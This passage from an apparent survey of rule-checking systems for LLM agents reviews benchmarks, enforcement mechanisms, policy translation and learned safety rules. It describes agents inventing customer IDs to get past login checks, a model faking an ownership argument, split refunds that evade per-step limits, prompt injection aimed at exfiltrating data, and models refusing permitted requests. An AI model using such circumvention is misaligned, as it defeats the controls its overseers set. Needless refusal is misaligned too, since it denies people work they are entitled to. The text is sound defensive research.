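Besides affecting reasoning quality, the graph reduced the number of answers given before the switch, from 13 to 3, and doubled the number of outdated answers, from 7 to 14. Because it changed which episodes reached the later stage, the 33 episodes used to calculate its 94% may not be comparable with the base agent's 30. Selecting cases by something the treatment influences can bias an estimated effect even in a randomized experiment. The result is also fragile, since one more wrong answer from the agent with the graph would raise the p-value from 0.038 to about 0.10.

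The agents made two errors each in reasoning quality with and without the monitors, so there was almost no room for improvement. The data don't show whether the monitors have no effect on reasoning quality or would help with a harder rule.

The line between the two measures is also uncertain. Alderete and colleagues treat an outdated answer as one the agent gave before it could see any sign of the change, but they classify episodes by counting activations. An agent that tried A and B again, saw the detector stay dark and still answered "A and B" would fall into the same group, although it had ignored the evidence. The monitors' success suggests that such episodes occurred, because a monitor that looks for a broken rule could hardly prevent an answer given before the rule had failed.

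The experiments included no agent with the monitors but without the graph. The program could have sent the monitors' notification to the base agent, although Alderete and colleagues argue that the monitors need a graph to modify. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the notification would have worked alone, or how much of the gain each component would account for if the monitors were added first. The base agent adapted without any monitor in 22 episodes of the hardest version, which weakens their conclusion that the rule-change monitor had to fire. They base that conclusion on the monitor having fired in every episode in which the full system adapted.

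### A missing hypothesis that the designers supplied

The designers supplied the new possibility in these experiments. They knew that the rule would change, and they wrote both the monitor that detects the change and the sentence that informs the agent of it. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that the system selects among prepared hypotheses and doesn't form new ones. Stating in the original prompt that the rule might change could have had the same effect, but they did not test this.

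Agents sometimes failed even with a correct hint. In another version, the right objects activated the detector only 70% of the time. The monitor for random activation fired in 77% of these episodes and added a stage with instructions to repeat the tests. The right combination would fail three times in a row less than 3% of the time, so a few repetitions should have settled most cases. Yet the full system was right in 73% of episodes, and the other two agents in 77%. When the order of placement mattered, the full system succeeded in 30% of episodes and the base agent in 20%, but this difference could be due to chance.

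A shop is more like these noisy versions than the main experiment. Price tests are slow, expensive and noisy, while the detector responds immediately and for free. Sales may also drop for a reason nobody has written a monitor for. The results come from only one model family. The researchers also revised both the task and the agents over more than eleven rounds of experiments, so the monitors may fit this detector unusually well.

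A more demanding proposed test would have the agent keep its memory over many episodes, with new objects in each. If the agent began to look for rule changes without a monitor for them, it would have learned from experience to consider a possibility that its designers had not supplied.

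## Rule checks tested on three agent benchmarks

An agent that proposes more kinds of action will probably propose more forbidden ones, so it depends more on its rule checker. Chimera's benchmark tested a checker in a single shop, where the rules were a few limits on two numbers. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied rules for a much wider range of agents. They reviewed 80 safety benchmarks to find how many contain rules a program could check, worked out which rules a program can enforce, and measured how the checks affect an agent's success at its tasks.

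### Benchmarks without checkable rules

The review covers benchmarks from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the safety or security of agents that call tools.

| Requirements the agent receives | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| General goals only | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for all tasks | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for individual tasks | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) give the agent no verifiable requirements. Some state only a general goal, typically one like "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". Others state no requirements, and their designers expect the agent to use common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent should refuse to forge a passport, although its instructions don't prioritize safety over the user's request.

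Benchmark designers also disagree about what common sense requires. In MobileSafetyBench, an agent must always ask before it shares private information, while in MPCI it should share confidential information in some social settings and refuse in others. A checker built for MobileSafetyBench could therefore block correct behaviour in MPCI.

All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for every task test specialized agents, which have narrow jobs. The airline agent in τ²-Bench has 16 tools, so its designers can consider each one individually, but they could hardly do this for an agent that controls a whole computer. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialized agents lacked verifiable rules for every task. Hong and colleagues considered deriving the missing rules from the test cases, but found that the cases often contradicted each other. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark of sales and customer-service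 work, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, while another requires it to answer nearly the same question.

The 85% figure is based on what researchers test, which may differ from what companies need. Banks and hospitals often already have written procedures but struggle to turn them into conditions a program can evaluate.

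### Six ways to enforce a rule

Hong and colleagues then examined the policies for τ²-Bench's airline agent and CAR-bench's in-car voice assistant. They added MedAgentBench, whose agent works with medical records, to cover a field with higher stakes. MedAgentBench had no safety rules, so they used language models to write 88, some from a description of the agent's tools and others from an analysis of possible hazards. They removed from all three sets any statements that do not constrain the agent, such as the fact that a user's profile contains an e-mail address. For each of the 126 remaining requirements, they judged whether any of six mechanisms could enforce it.

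| Mechanism | What the program does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a tool call's arguments before the tool runs | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Restricts the form of the model's output | Reject anything that is neither a valid airline tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of calls | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in |
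| Information flow | Tracks where data came from and where it may go | Keep other passengers' data away from the agent |
| User confirmation | Obtains consent directly from the user | Display a fixed confirmation request before cancelling |
| Response template | Replaces the model's text with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

Chimera's Guardian and CSL-Core rely mainly on API validation. Confirmation and templates replace the model in part of the conversation, where it might otherwise report consent that the customer never gave or misstate the refund.

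Rules about information flow are the hardest to enforce because the program has to track what influenced each call. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of an agent that summarizes a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent then reads a confidential file and tries to send an e-mail. Agents are allowed to use the e-mail tool, so checking only the tool's name would miss the problem. Palumbo and colleagues' program, FORGE, records which earlier documents and tool results could have influenced each action. It blocks a message to an outsider if those sources include both untrusted text and confidential data.

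Few of the requirements in the three benchmarks need anything so elaborate:

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable | Share | Enforceable ones that API validation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 | 82% | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% | 47% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% | 66% |

Schema constraints, confirmation and templates bring coverage to 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information flow.

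The 74% depends heavily on the medical rules, which no hospital wrote. In the policies that came with the other two benchmarks, 59 of 69 requirements (86%) are enforceable. A requirement can also be enforceable in principle but difficult to enforce in practice. The researchers built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, because one was already in place and ten needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The percentages also give every requirement equal weight, so a rule against treating the wrong patient counts as much as a rule about the form of a message.

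### What resists enforcement

The 33 requirements that no mechanism could enforce are mostly of four kinds:

- Style: a medical assistant must remain neutral.
- No fabrication: the airline agent may give only information that came from the user or a tool.
- Procedure: when booking a flight, the agent should ask for the customer's details first and the trip details second.
- Common sense: the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

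Some of these rules become enforceable if someone rewrites them. For the last example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but it is a different rule. A customer who writes "I want money for this delay" has asked explicitly but would get nothing. The agent could also still bring up compensation itself and ask the customer to type the word, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

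Dividing the work between two agents, one for each stage, could enforce the booking procedure. This is stricter than the original, since a customer who starts with "I need to be in Denver on Friday" might have to repeat it later. The researchers see such rewrites as a trade-off between the effort of building them and the remaining risk. They would leave requirements such as "no fabrication" to a judging model.

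Even when a rule looks precise, a programmer may have to choose how to interpret it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested checks that a language model had translated from written policies. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a booking is changed. If the agent announces three changes and the customer answers "yes", that could count as consent to all three or only to the first. Among the tool calls that an unchecked agent used to change something, 66.3% broke the airline's rules under the strict reading and 36.8% under the lenient one.

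The same policy forbids changing the flights of a basic economy booking but permits changing the cabin. Both changes use the same tool, and the translated rule blocked that tool for all basic economy bookings, so it refused legitimate upgrades. A hand-written set of rules contained the same mistake.

### Violations and task success

The agent had the full policy in its prompt whether or not a program enforced it. Without enforcement, the checks still ran but only recorded violations. A language model played the user. The original MedAgentBench lets the agent write its own web requests, but the researchers replaced these with eight specific tools, so they compared the checked agent with two unchecked ones on this benchmark.

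| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Violating runs without checks | Violating runs with checks | Success without checks | Success with checks | p-value for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, eight tools | 300 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
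| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, own web requests | 300 | 39% | 0% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

Agents with the checks have zero violations in the table by definition, because a violation is a call that one of the checks would block. The table would still show zero if a check contained an error.

To check ticket ownership, for example, the researchers added the customer's ID to the arguments of the cancellation tool, and the program compares that ID with the ticket owner's. But the language model fills in that argument, so it could copy the owner's ID from the ticket and pass the check unless the program also confirms that the ID belongs to the customer in the conversation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having its checker read such facts from the company's database.

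The unchecked rates were measured, but they are not exact. For GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, the researchers could not classify another 10% of runs, so the true rate is between 20% and 30%. GPT-5 broke rules much more often when users were hostile. In 50 medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent, it broke a rule in 62% of runs with the eight tools and in 78% when it wrote its own web requests.

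Task success rose in every row, but the τ²-Bench gains could easily be chance. GPT-4o solved six more tasks out of 50 and GPT-5 solved one more, and the experiment is too small on that benchmark to rule out a modest loss. On MedAgentBench, the gain is significant only when compared with the eight tools. The experiment gives good evidence of a benefit on CAR-bench and weaker evidence on the other two benchmarks.

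### Why success did not fall

Hong and colleagues offer an explanation based on the records of the runs. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message with the reason and the requirement the call broke. The agent can use this message to find a permitted way to do the task. Without the check, it would have carried out the forbidden action and finished with the wrong result.

They did not test this explanation, but Sankar and colleagues compared refusals with and without a stated reason. Their checker, written in the proof language Lean, guarded five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench.

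| | No checker | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with the broken rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | none | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Refusals without a reason lowered task success significantly (p = 0.007), while refusals with a reason did not (p = 0.21), though the two-point difference between them may be due to chance (p = 0.13). Giving a reason helped agents meet the missing requirement, for instance by getting the customer's confirmation, and then repeat the call successfully. Even with a reason, agents eventually carried out only 9% of refused actions, but many of the rest were actions that no agent should have carried out.

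Repair would have helped even less often. Sankar and colleagues replayed the 1,613 calls that the policy had blocked and found that only 252 had failed because of an argument's value. A search program found a permitted substitute for 88, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The remaining calls needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's consent, or should not have happened at all. In Chimera's shop, by contrast, nearly every forbidden price is close to a permitted one.

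Checks can also raise success because of how τ²-Bench scores tasks. Its airline tool will cancel a flight that has already been flown, and the benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one. A forbidden cancellation therefore usually means a failed task, and blocking it gives the agent another chance. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that four simple checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition showed nearly the same gain. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked an action.

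In τ²-Bench's online shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, neither Reddy and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues found that rule checks significantly changed task success. Some runs there also passed the benchmark despite breaking a rule. Under the strict reading of the confirmation rule, 52 of the 239 successful runs without checks in Yu and colleagues' test contained a violation.

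### Where checks lowered success

Yu and colleagues also tested their checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The main rule let the agent send money or messages only to recipients the user had named, except that it could also pay people in the account's history. They measured success at ordinary tasks with no attack.

| Type of work | Successful attacks, without and with checks | Ordinary tasks solved, without and with checks |
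|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% and 3.6% | 75.0% and 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% and 0.0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% and 0.0% | 87.5% and 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% and 0.0% | 90.5% and 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but those in office work and messaging are statistically significant. A typical messaging task is to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent finds the article's address in a message, where it would also find an attacker's address, and the rule cannot distinguish the two. A better error message would not help, because the rule leaves no permitted way to do the task. Yu and colleagues' employer has not released the program, so others cannot easily repeat the test.

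Sankar and colleagues saw a similar loss on DTap, another benchmark with attacks, when they let agents read data but not change it. Success at ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks seldom require changes, success stayed at about 75%, while the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The restrictive rules, rather than checking itself, therefore caused the loss.

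A wrong check does harm even when the policy behind it is reasonable. Reddy and colleagues wrote a check on baggage allowances that blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were part of the correct solution. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Agents may also give up too soon. *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of coding agents with learned safety rules, reports that 55 of 300 runs lost some harmless work, and identifies giving up too early after a blocked step as the main remaining problem.

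Rules written separately for each task can reduce the number of runs that agents complete only slightly. In *Sapien* (2026), a program generates such rules before the agent starts. Agents completed 43 of 80 runs with these rules, compared with 45 without them. Some runs failed because the generator had no access to the agent's working environment and left out a tool that the agent needed.

A rule check that blocks forbidden actions cannot supply a step that the agent forgot. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of the trials that tested for one, and most failures in those trials came from missing steps.

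### Stronger models

Despite the drop from 52% to 20% between GPT-4o and GPT-5, later models still break rules often, so checks may still be needed. In Reddy and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 triggered a check in 43 of 250 airline runs, and the checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers call this result suggestive because they did not repeat the test.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to induce policy violations. With the policy in its prompt, the model made a forbidden call in 13 to 15% of these cases. It also refused about 9% of permitted requests. Each violation misused a tool that the agent was allowed to use, for example by making a transfer above the limit. The researchers kept only cases that a program could classify, so a checker with the same rules and information could have blocked these calls.

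*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were among the best, and each committed a violation in 22 to 24% of the runs it answered. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates cannot be compared with those on τ²-Bench, because the tasks and rules differ, and some of the violations may be of kinds that no program could detect.

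As models improve, the accuracy of the checks will matter more. Suppose a check catches every forbidden call but also blocks 1% of permitted ones. If 20% of an agent's calls are forbidden, the check correctly blocks 200 of every 1,000 calls and wrongly blocks 8. If a better model makes only 5 forbidden calls in 1,000, the same check wrongly blocks about 10, twice as many as it blocks correctly. An owner might still accept that ratio for irreversible payments, but probably not for weekly changes to candle prices.

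## Where the rules come from

A rule checker enforces whatever rules it has, so an error in the rules carries over into the agent's behaviour. Akarlar wrote Chimera's rules himself. Developers can also have a language model translate a written policy into rules, or have a program learn rules from behaviour that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

Rules written by experts can miss unsafe behavior or flag safe behavior. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two expert rule sets written in AgentSpec, a language for agents' safety rules. The set for agents that run Python code caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but raised 31 false alarms. The set for simulated household robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. Yet AgentSpec had eliminated every hazardous action in an earlier test on robots, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026),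 a survey of 38 studies. Rules that cover the hazards their writers expected may miss most of the hazards in a different test.

### Rules translated from text

Writing rules by hand is also slow. Hong and colleagues built checks for only 23 of the 88 medical rules in their study. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe how their company, Sondera, automates the work. Gemini 3 Pro receives the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the written policy, and writes rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for permitting and forbidding requests. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the policy's meaning.

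Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from Hong and colleagues' medical experiment through the new rules. The rules blocked all 99 hostile-user runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, but also 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which it tried to do so. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but a recorded one can't, so the test doesn't show how much work an agent could still do under these rules. Mondl and colleagues did not set out to measure that.

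The policy text alone was also not enough. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired, 14 came from Hong and colleagues' handwritten program, which the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe into Cedar.

### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

Cedar's tools can check that a rule is well formed, but not that it expresses the intended policy. Dantas and colleagues consider this gap the main bottleneck in making agents verifiably safe. Their clearest figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into the formal language PDDL. GPT-4o's translations were valid in 96.1% of cases but correct in only 24.8%. The best model with special training produced correct translations in 34.2% of cases.

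Newer models do better, at least on access rules. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which reasoning models reproduced the intended policy in 93.7% of cases, compared with 45.8% for models without step-by-step reasoning.

Vatsa and colleagues give an example of a plausible but incorrect translation. A musician shares her new album through a web app, and her policy includes the sentence "Band members may download any track." A model could give every user a role and permit downloads if the role is "band member". This rule is valid and reads like the original, but it lets the members of every band on the app download her album. The correct rule must link the track to its album, the album to its band, and the band to a list of members. If the program's vocabulary contains only roles, no later check can detect the error, because every check uses the same vocabulary.

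Before a model writes the policy, AutoCedar breaks it into single conditions and shows each one, beside its source sentence, to a person or another language model for review. From the approved conditions, a program calculates which requests the final policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's prover either confirms that it stays within these bounds or returns a request that the policy handles wrongly.

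In a test with 200 written requirements, AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In another 19 cases, the policy passed AutoCedar's checks but differed from the reference. Both methods received the correct vocabulary in advance, so this test could not reveal mistakes like the one about band members.

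Test cases can also reveal such errors. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates access rules, then generates and runs tests automatically. For the album, a good test would have a member of a different band request a download. A model that has misread the sentence may not generate that test, so someone who knows the policy's purpose should write some of the tests.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate the formal rule back into ordinary language, formalize that text again, and use a program to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation is wrong, but equivalence is weaker evidence that the translations are right. For example, the faulty album rule would probably become "users with the role of band member may download tracks", and formalizing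 that sentence would produce the same faulty rule.

### Deriving rules from causes

Some policies, such as "merge safely into heavy traffic", state a goal without the conditions for reaching it, so a checker has nothing to evaluate. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) treat the goal as an effect and look for its causes. A cause is necessary if the goal cannot be reached without it. A set of causes is sufficient if the goal is always reached when all of them are present. Necessary causes are useful for writing prohibitions. For example, if tyre grip is necessary for holding a constant speed safely, a checker can forbid the car to hold its speed on ice.

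GPT-4o mini does all the reasoning in their experiment:

1. It lists possible causes of the goal.
2. It merges causes that overlap.
3. It translates each remaining cause into a logical formula.
4. It judges which causes are necessary by removing them one at a time, and which sets are sufficient by adding causes until the goal seems guaranteed.

The model uses a list of German traffic laws and physical principles, which the researchers extended with ChatGPT. The causal knowledge therefore comes from text and the model's judgment, not from driving data or a simulator.

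Both scenarios that Rehan and colleagues report contain logical errors. For merging into traffic, the model reduced eight causes to four. It first classified only two as necessary, the driver's control of the car and a suitable speed. In the removal test, it then classified each of the four as necessary by itself, including the other two, a safe distance and a clear path. Although Rehan and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions between causes, the two results contradict each other, because a necessary set with only one member is a necessary cause.

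In the other scenario, the car must hold a constant speed on a highway. The model produced two sufficient sets. Both include control, a legal speed and enough grip, but one adds "no obstacles" and the other adds "no sudden changes in traffic conditions". According to the second set, the car can safely hold its speed with an obstacle in its path.

The formulas can also change a cause's meaning. For "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely", the model produced

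$$\forall x\,\big(\neg \text{dense}(x) \rightarrow \text{sd\_front}(x) \land \text{sd\_rear}(x)\big)$$

which means that whenever traffic is not dense, the car has a safe distance in front and behind. The original phrase was a requirement, while the formula is a prediction, and a false one, since a driver can tailgate the only other car on the road.

Rehan and colleagues also describe a verification engine but report no results for it. The engine would check each formula's syntax and vocabulary, use a theorem prover to look for contradictions with existing rules, and test whether the new rule preserves required safety properties. The tailgating formula would pass the syntax check, and it would pass the contradiction check unless it conflicted with existing rules.

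A driving simulator would be better than GPT-4o mini for identifying causes. Researchers could intervene in the simulation to remove one condition, for instance by reducing the tyres' grip, and measure how often the manoeuvre then fails.

### Learning rules from labelled behaviour

AutoSpec learns rules from traces, each of which is a step-by-step record of one agent run. People label each trace safe or unsafe as a whole, so they don't have to identify the step that caused the problem. A predicate is a small program that returns true or false for a single step, such as "deletes files" or "uses the network". A rule combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and flags a trace if the rule is true of at least one step.

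Finding such a rule is a task for inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. It starts with background facts B, here the predicates that are true of each step, along with positive and negative examples. It searches for a hypothesis H that implies every positive example e⁺ and no negative example e⁻:

$$B \cup H \models e^{+} \quad\text{and}\quad B \cup H \not\models e^{-}$$

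The search is hard because there are many possible rules. A rule can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so n predicates give 3ⁿ - 1 combinations. AutoSpec's libraries contain 16 to 24 predicates, which give between 43 million and 282 billion combinations, not counting rules that use "or".

AutoSpec narrows the search by starting from an expert's rule and repairing its mistakes. In each round, a program lists the unsafe traces that the rule missed and the safe traces that it flagged. A solver called ILASP looks for the shortest combination of predicates that is true of the missed traces and false for the false alarms. The program uses these predicates to edit the rule by adding a condition, an exception or an alternative, or by removing a condition. It tries each edited rule on all the labelled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

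$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed}}$$

A score of 1 means that the rule caught every unsafe trace without a false alarm.

### A toy example with five traces

Suppose the candle shop's agent can offer discounts and free delivery. The owner has labelled five one-step traces, and the expert's rule is to block every big discount.

| Trace | Label | Big discount | Clearance item | Free delivery | Abroad |
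|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 40% off a bestseller | Unsafe | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. 40% off old Christmas candles | Safe | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3. 50% off cracked candles, delivered free nearby | Safe | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Heavy order sent abroad free | Unsafe | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5. Order sent abroad, customer pays | Safe | no | no | no | yes |

The rule catches trace 1, misses trace 4 and raises false alarms on traces 2 and 3. Its F1 score is 2 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4.

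To repair the rule, the solver needs a predicate that is true of trace 4 and false of traces 2 and 3. "Free delivery" fails because it is also true of trace 3, but "abroad" works. "Clearance item" is true of both false alarms, which makes it a good exception. Adding only the exception raises the score to 0.67, and adding only "abroad" as an alternative raises it to 0.57. Making both edits raises it to 0.8, so the program keeps both.

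The new rule catches both unsafe traces but flags trace 5 too. That trace was not among the original rule's mistakes, so the solver did not use it in the first round. In the second round, the program finds that only "free delivery" distinguishes trace 4 from trace 5 and adds that condition. The final rule blocks free delivery abroad and big discounts on anything except clearance items. It makes no mistakes on the five traces.

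Replacing "free delivery abroad" with "free delivery of anything except clearance items" gives another rule that fits the labelled traces perfectly, but it would block free delivery of an ordinary order to the next street. One more labelled trace could be enough to distinguish between the two rules. But the program could not have found the better rule if nobody had written the predicate "abroad".

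### How well the learned rules worked

Ma and colleagues used 191 traces of agents running Python code and 100 of simulated household robots. They compared AutoSpec with the expert rules, a language model that classified traces after seeing five examples of each label, AutoSpec without the logic solver, and a random search for edits.

| Method | Code: false alarms | Code: missed | Code: F1 | Robots: false alarms | Robots: missed | Robots: F1 |
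|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Language model | 0 | 12 | 0.813 | 9 | 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without the solver | 0 | 26 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 0.667 |
| Random search | 32 | 1 | 0.692 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The paper presents these as results on traces held out from learning, but the numbers don't fit that description. The robot results include all 52 unsafe traces in the robot data. In the code results, AutoSpec's precision implies 48 unsafe traces, while the other methods' figures imply 38. AutoSpec's two F1 scores also match those that Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for the traces it learned from. The table probably overstates how well the rules would work on new tasks.

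A separate experiment gives a better estimate. AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the other 30%. The code rules caught 91.7% of unsafe traces and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.957. The robot rules caught 88.9%, and 80% of their alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.842. With 30 robot traces in the test, these percentages fit 16 of 18 unsafe traces caught and 4 of 12 safe ones flagged. False alarms at that rate would interrupt a household robot often.

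Both scores are still well above those of the expert rules. The language model's score of 0.881 on the robot traces is higher than AutoSpec's 0.842, but the two scores come from different sets of traces.

The code test may also have been too easy. GPT-5.1-Codex generated the safe traces, following prompts to avoid operations that trigger the security predicates. Rules built from the same kind of predicates can separate these traces from unsafe ones more easily than they could separate safe and unsafe traces from ordinary work.

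People can read and correct learned rules. Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 for ease of modification, compared with 2.73 for the language model's decisions. Learning still requires experts to write the predicates, people to label the traces, and examples of harm. A shop can learn a discount rule from a few bad discounts, but it should write the rule against emptying the bank account in advance.

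### Permitted steps that add up to harm

AutoSpec's rules apply to one step at a time. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent steals credentials by reading them in one step and contacting an outside server in another. The solver correctly picks out the predicates "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host", but a rule that requires both in the same step will not flag this trace, and a rule against either one alone would block routine work. Ma and colleagues suggest writing predicates that take earlier steps into account and leave rules about sequences to future work.

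A shop can lose money in the same way. Suppose a rule limits each refund to 100 dollars, and a customer talks the agent into five refunds of 80 dollars for one order. The rule permits each refund, but they total 400 dollars. The remedy is a rule that checks the order's refund history, so that a new refund plus all earlier ones cannot exceed what the customer paid.

The checker needs a record of earlier actions to enforce that rule, but Cedar does not keep one. Mondl and colleagues have an ordinary program compute facts about the session and pass them to Cedar. For example, one of their rules limits each session to one patient. The program stores the first patient's ID, compares it with the ID in each new call, and passes Cedar only the result, true or false. Cedar's tools cannot detect an error in that program, just as a proof of CSL-Core's rules does not cover the code that translates tool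 calls.

In other systems, the rules themselves depend on what happened earlier. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) used such rules to raise compliance on customer-service tasks from 48% to 93%. Agent-C, a system in Dantas and colleagues' survey, enforces rules about the order of calls, such as requiring a login before any access to data. It applies them while the model is still writing a call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of receiving a refusal. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

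Blocking individual steps can also fail because the agent looks for a way around the block. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, in which a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many invented customer IDs to get past the login and kept trying new ones after each refusal. Dantas and colleagues conclude that a checker should compare IDs with real records and help the agent find a permitted plan.

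The study used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which may partly explain the poor result. Hong and colleagues' GPT-5 agents solved at least as many tasks with checks as without them. The survey gives both the 5% figure and the Planetarium figures its lowest certainty rating, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers.

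## Causal Compose: checking prerequisites and predicted effects before acting

A rule checker can block only the harm that its rules describe. Suppose the candle shop's agent cuts the price so far that the staff can't pack all the orders in time. Every rule permits the new price because it is above cost and within the weekly limit. To avoid the late deliveries, the agent would have to predict how the cut affects the rest of the shop. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, present Causal Compose, a system that makes such predictions. It uses them to choose among permitted actions, as Chimera does, and also as a gate, a test that an action must pass before the agent carries it out.

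### Modules and their connections

Song and Cai call an agent modular if it works through several components that each have their own state and actions. A retail agent, for example, coordinates a payment service and a shipping service. They describe module k by

$$X_{k,t+1} = F_k(X_{k,t},\, A_{k,t},\, X_{P_k,t},\, U_{k,t})$$

Here X is the module's state at time t, and A is the action the agent takes in it. P_k is the set of the module's parents, the other modules that influence it directly. U represents unrecorded influences, and F_k is the mechanism that determines the module's next state from all of these.

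Each module logs its states, its actions and the changes that followed, and its local model of F_k is built from that log. To find the parents, the modules exchange short summaries of what the agent did, what changed and how long it took. A program matches events in one module with later changes in another and checks whether the direction and delay stay the same over repeated trials. In a test on 140 recorded runs, this cost 4.5 cents and found every connection and no false ones. Judging by the numbers, the graph probably had only about ten connections.

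The theory behind this step covers only missed connections. Let q be the chance that the agent takes the relevant action in a trial, and r the chance that the program detects the response. The program keeps a connection as soon as one of N trials shows a match, so the probability of missing any of M real connections is at most

$$M e^{-Nqr}$$

With ten connections, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 18 trials bring this below 1%. But if two unrelated modules appear to match by chance in 5% of trials, the same rule gives the program a 60% chance of keeping a false connection between them after 18 trials, and more trials raise that chance. Requiring several matches would help. Song and Cai's description mentions repeated responses, but their formula requires only one.

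Causal Compose also counts every action the agent has executed as an intervention, although a hidden factor may have influenced the agent's choice. Suppose the agent tends to correct payment details when a customer complains about a late parcel, and the warehouse sends late parcels the same day anyway. Payment corrections will repeatedly precede shipments in the logs by a consistent delay, and the program will record a causal connection that doesn't exist. Chimera's estimator has the same problem with unlogged context, and random trials would solve it in both systems.

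### Joining the local models

To predict a distant effect, Causal Compose runs the local models one after another along the connections. If all effects are proportional, one multiplies the strengths of the connections along each path from module k to module j, then adds up the paths:

$$T_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_{\text{paths } p \text{ from } k \text{ to } j} \Big( \text{product of } B_c \text{ over all connections } c \text{ on } p \Big)$$

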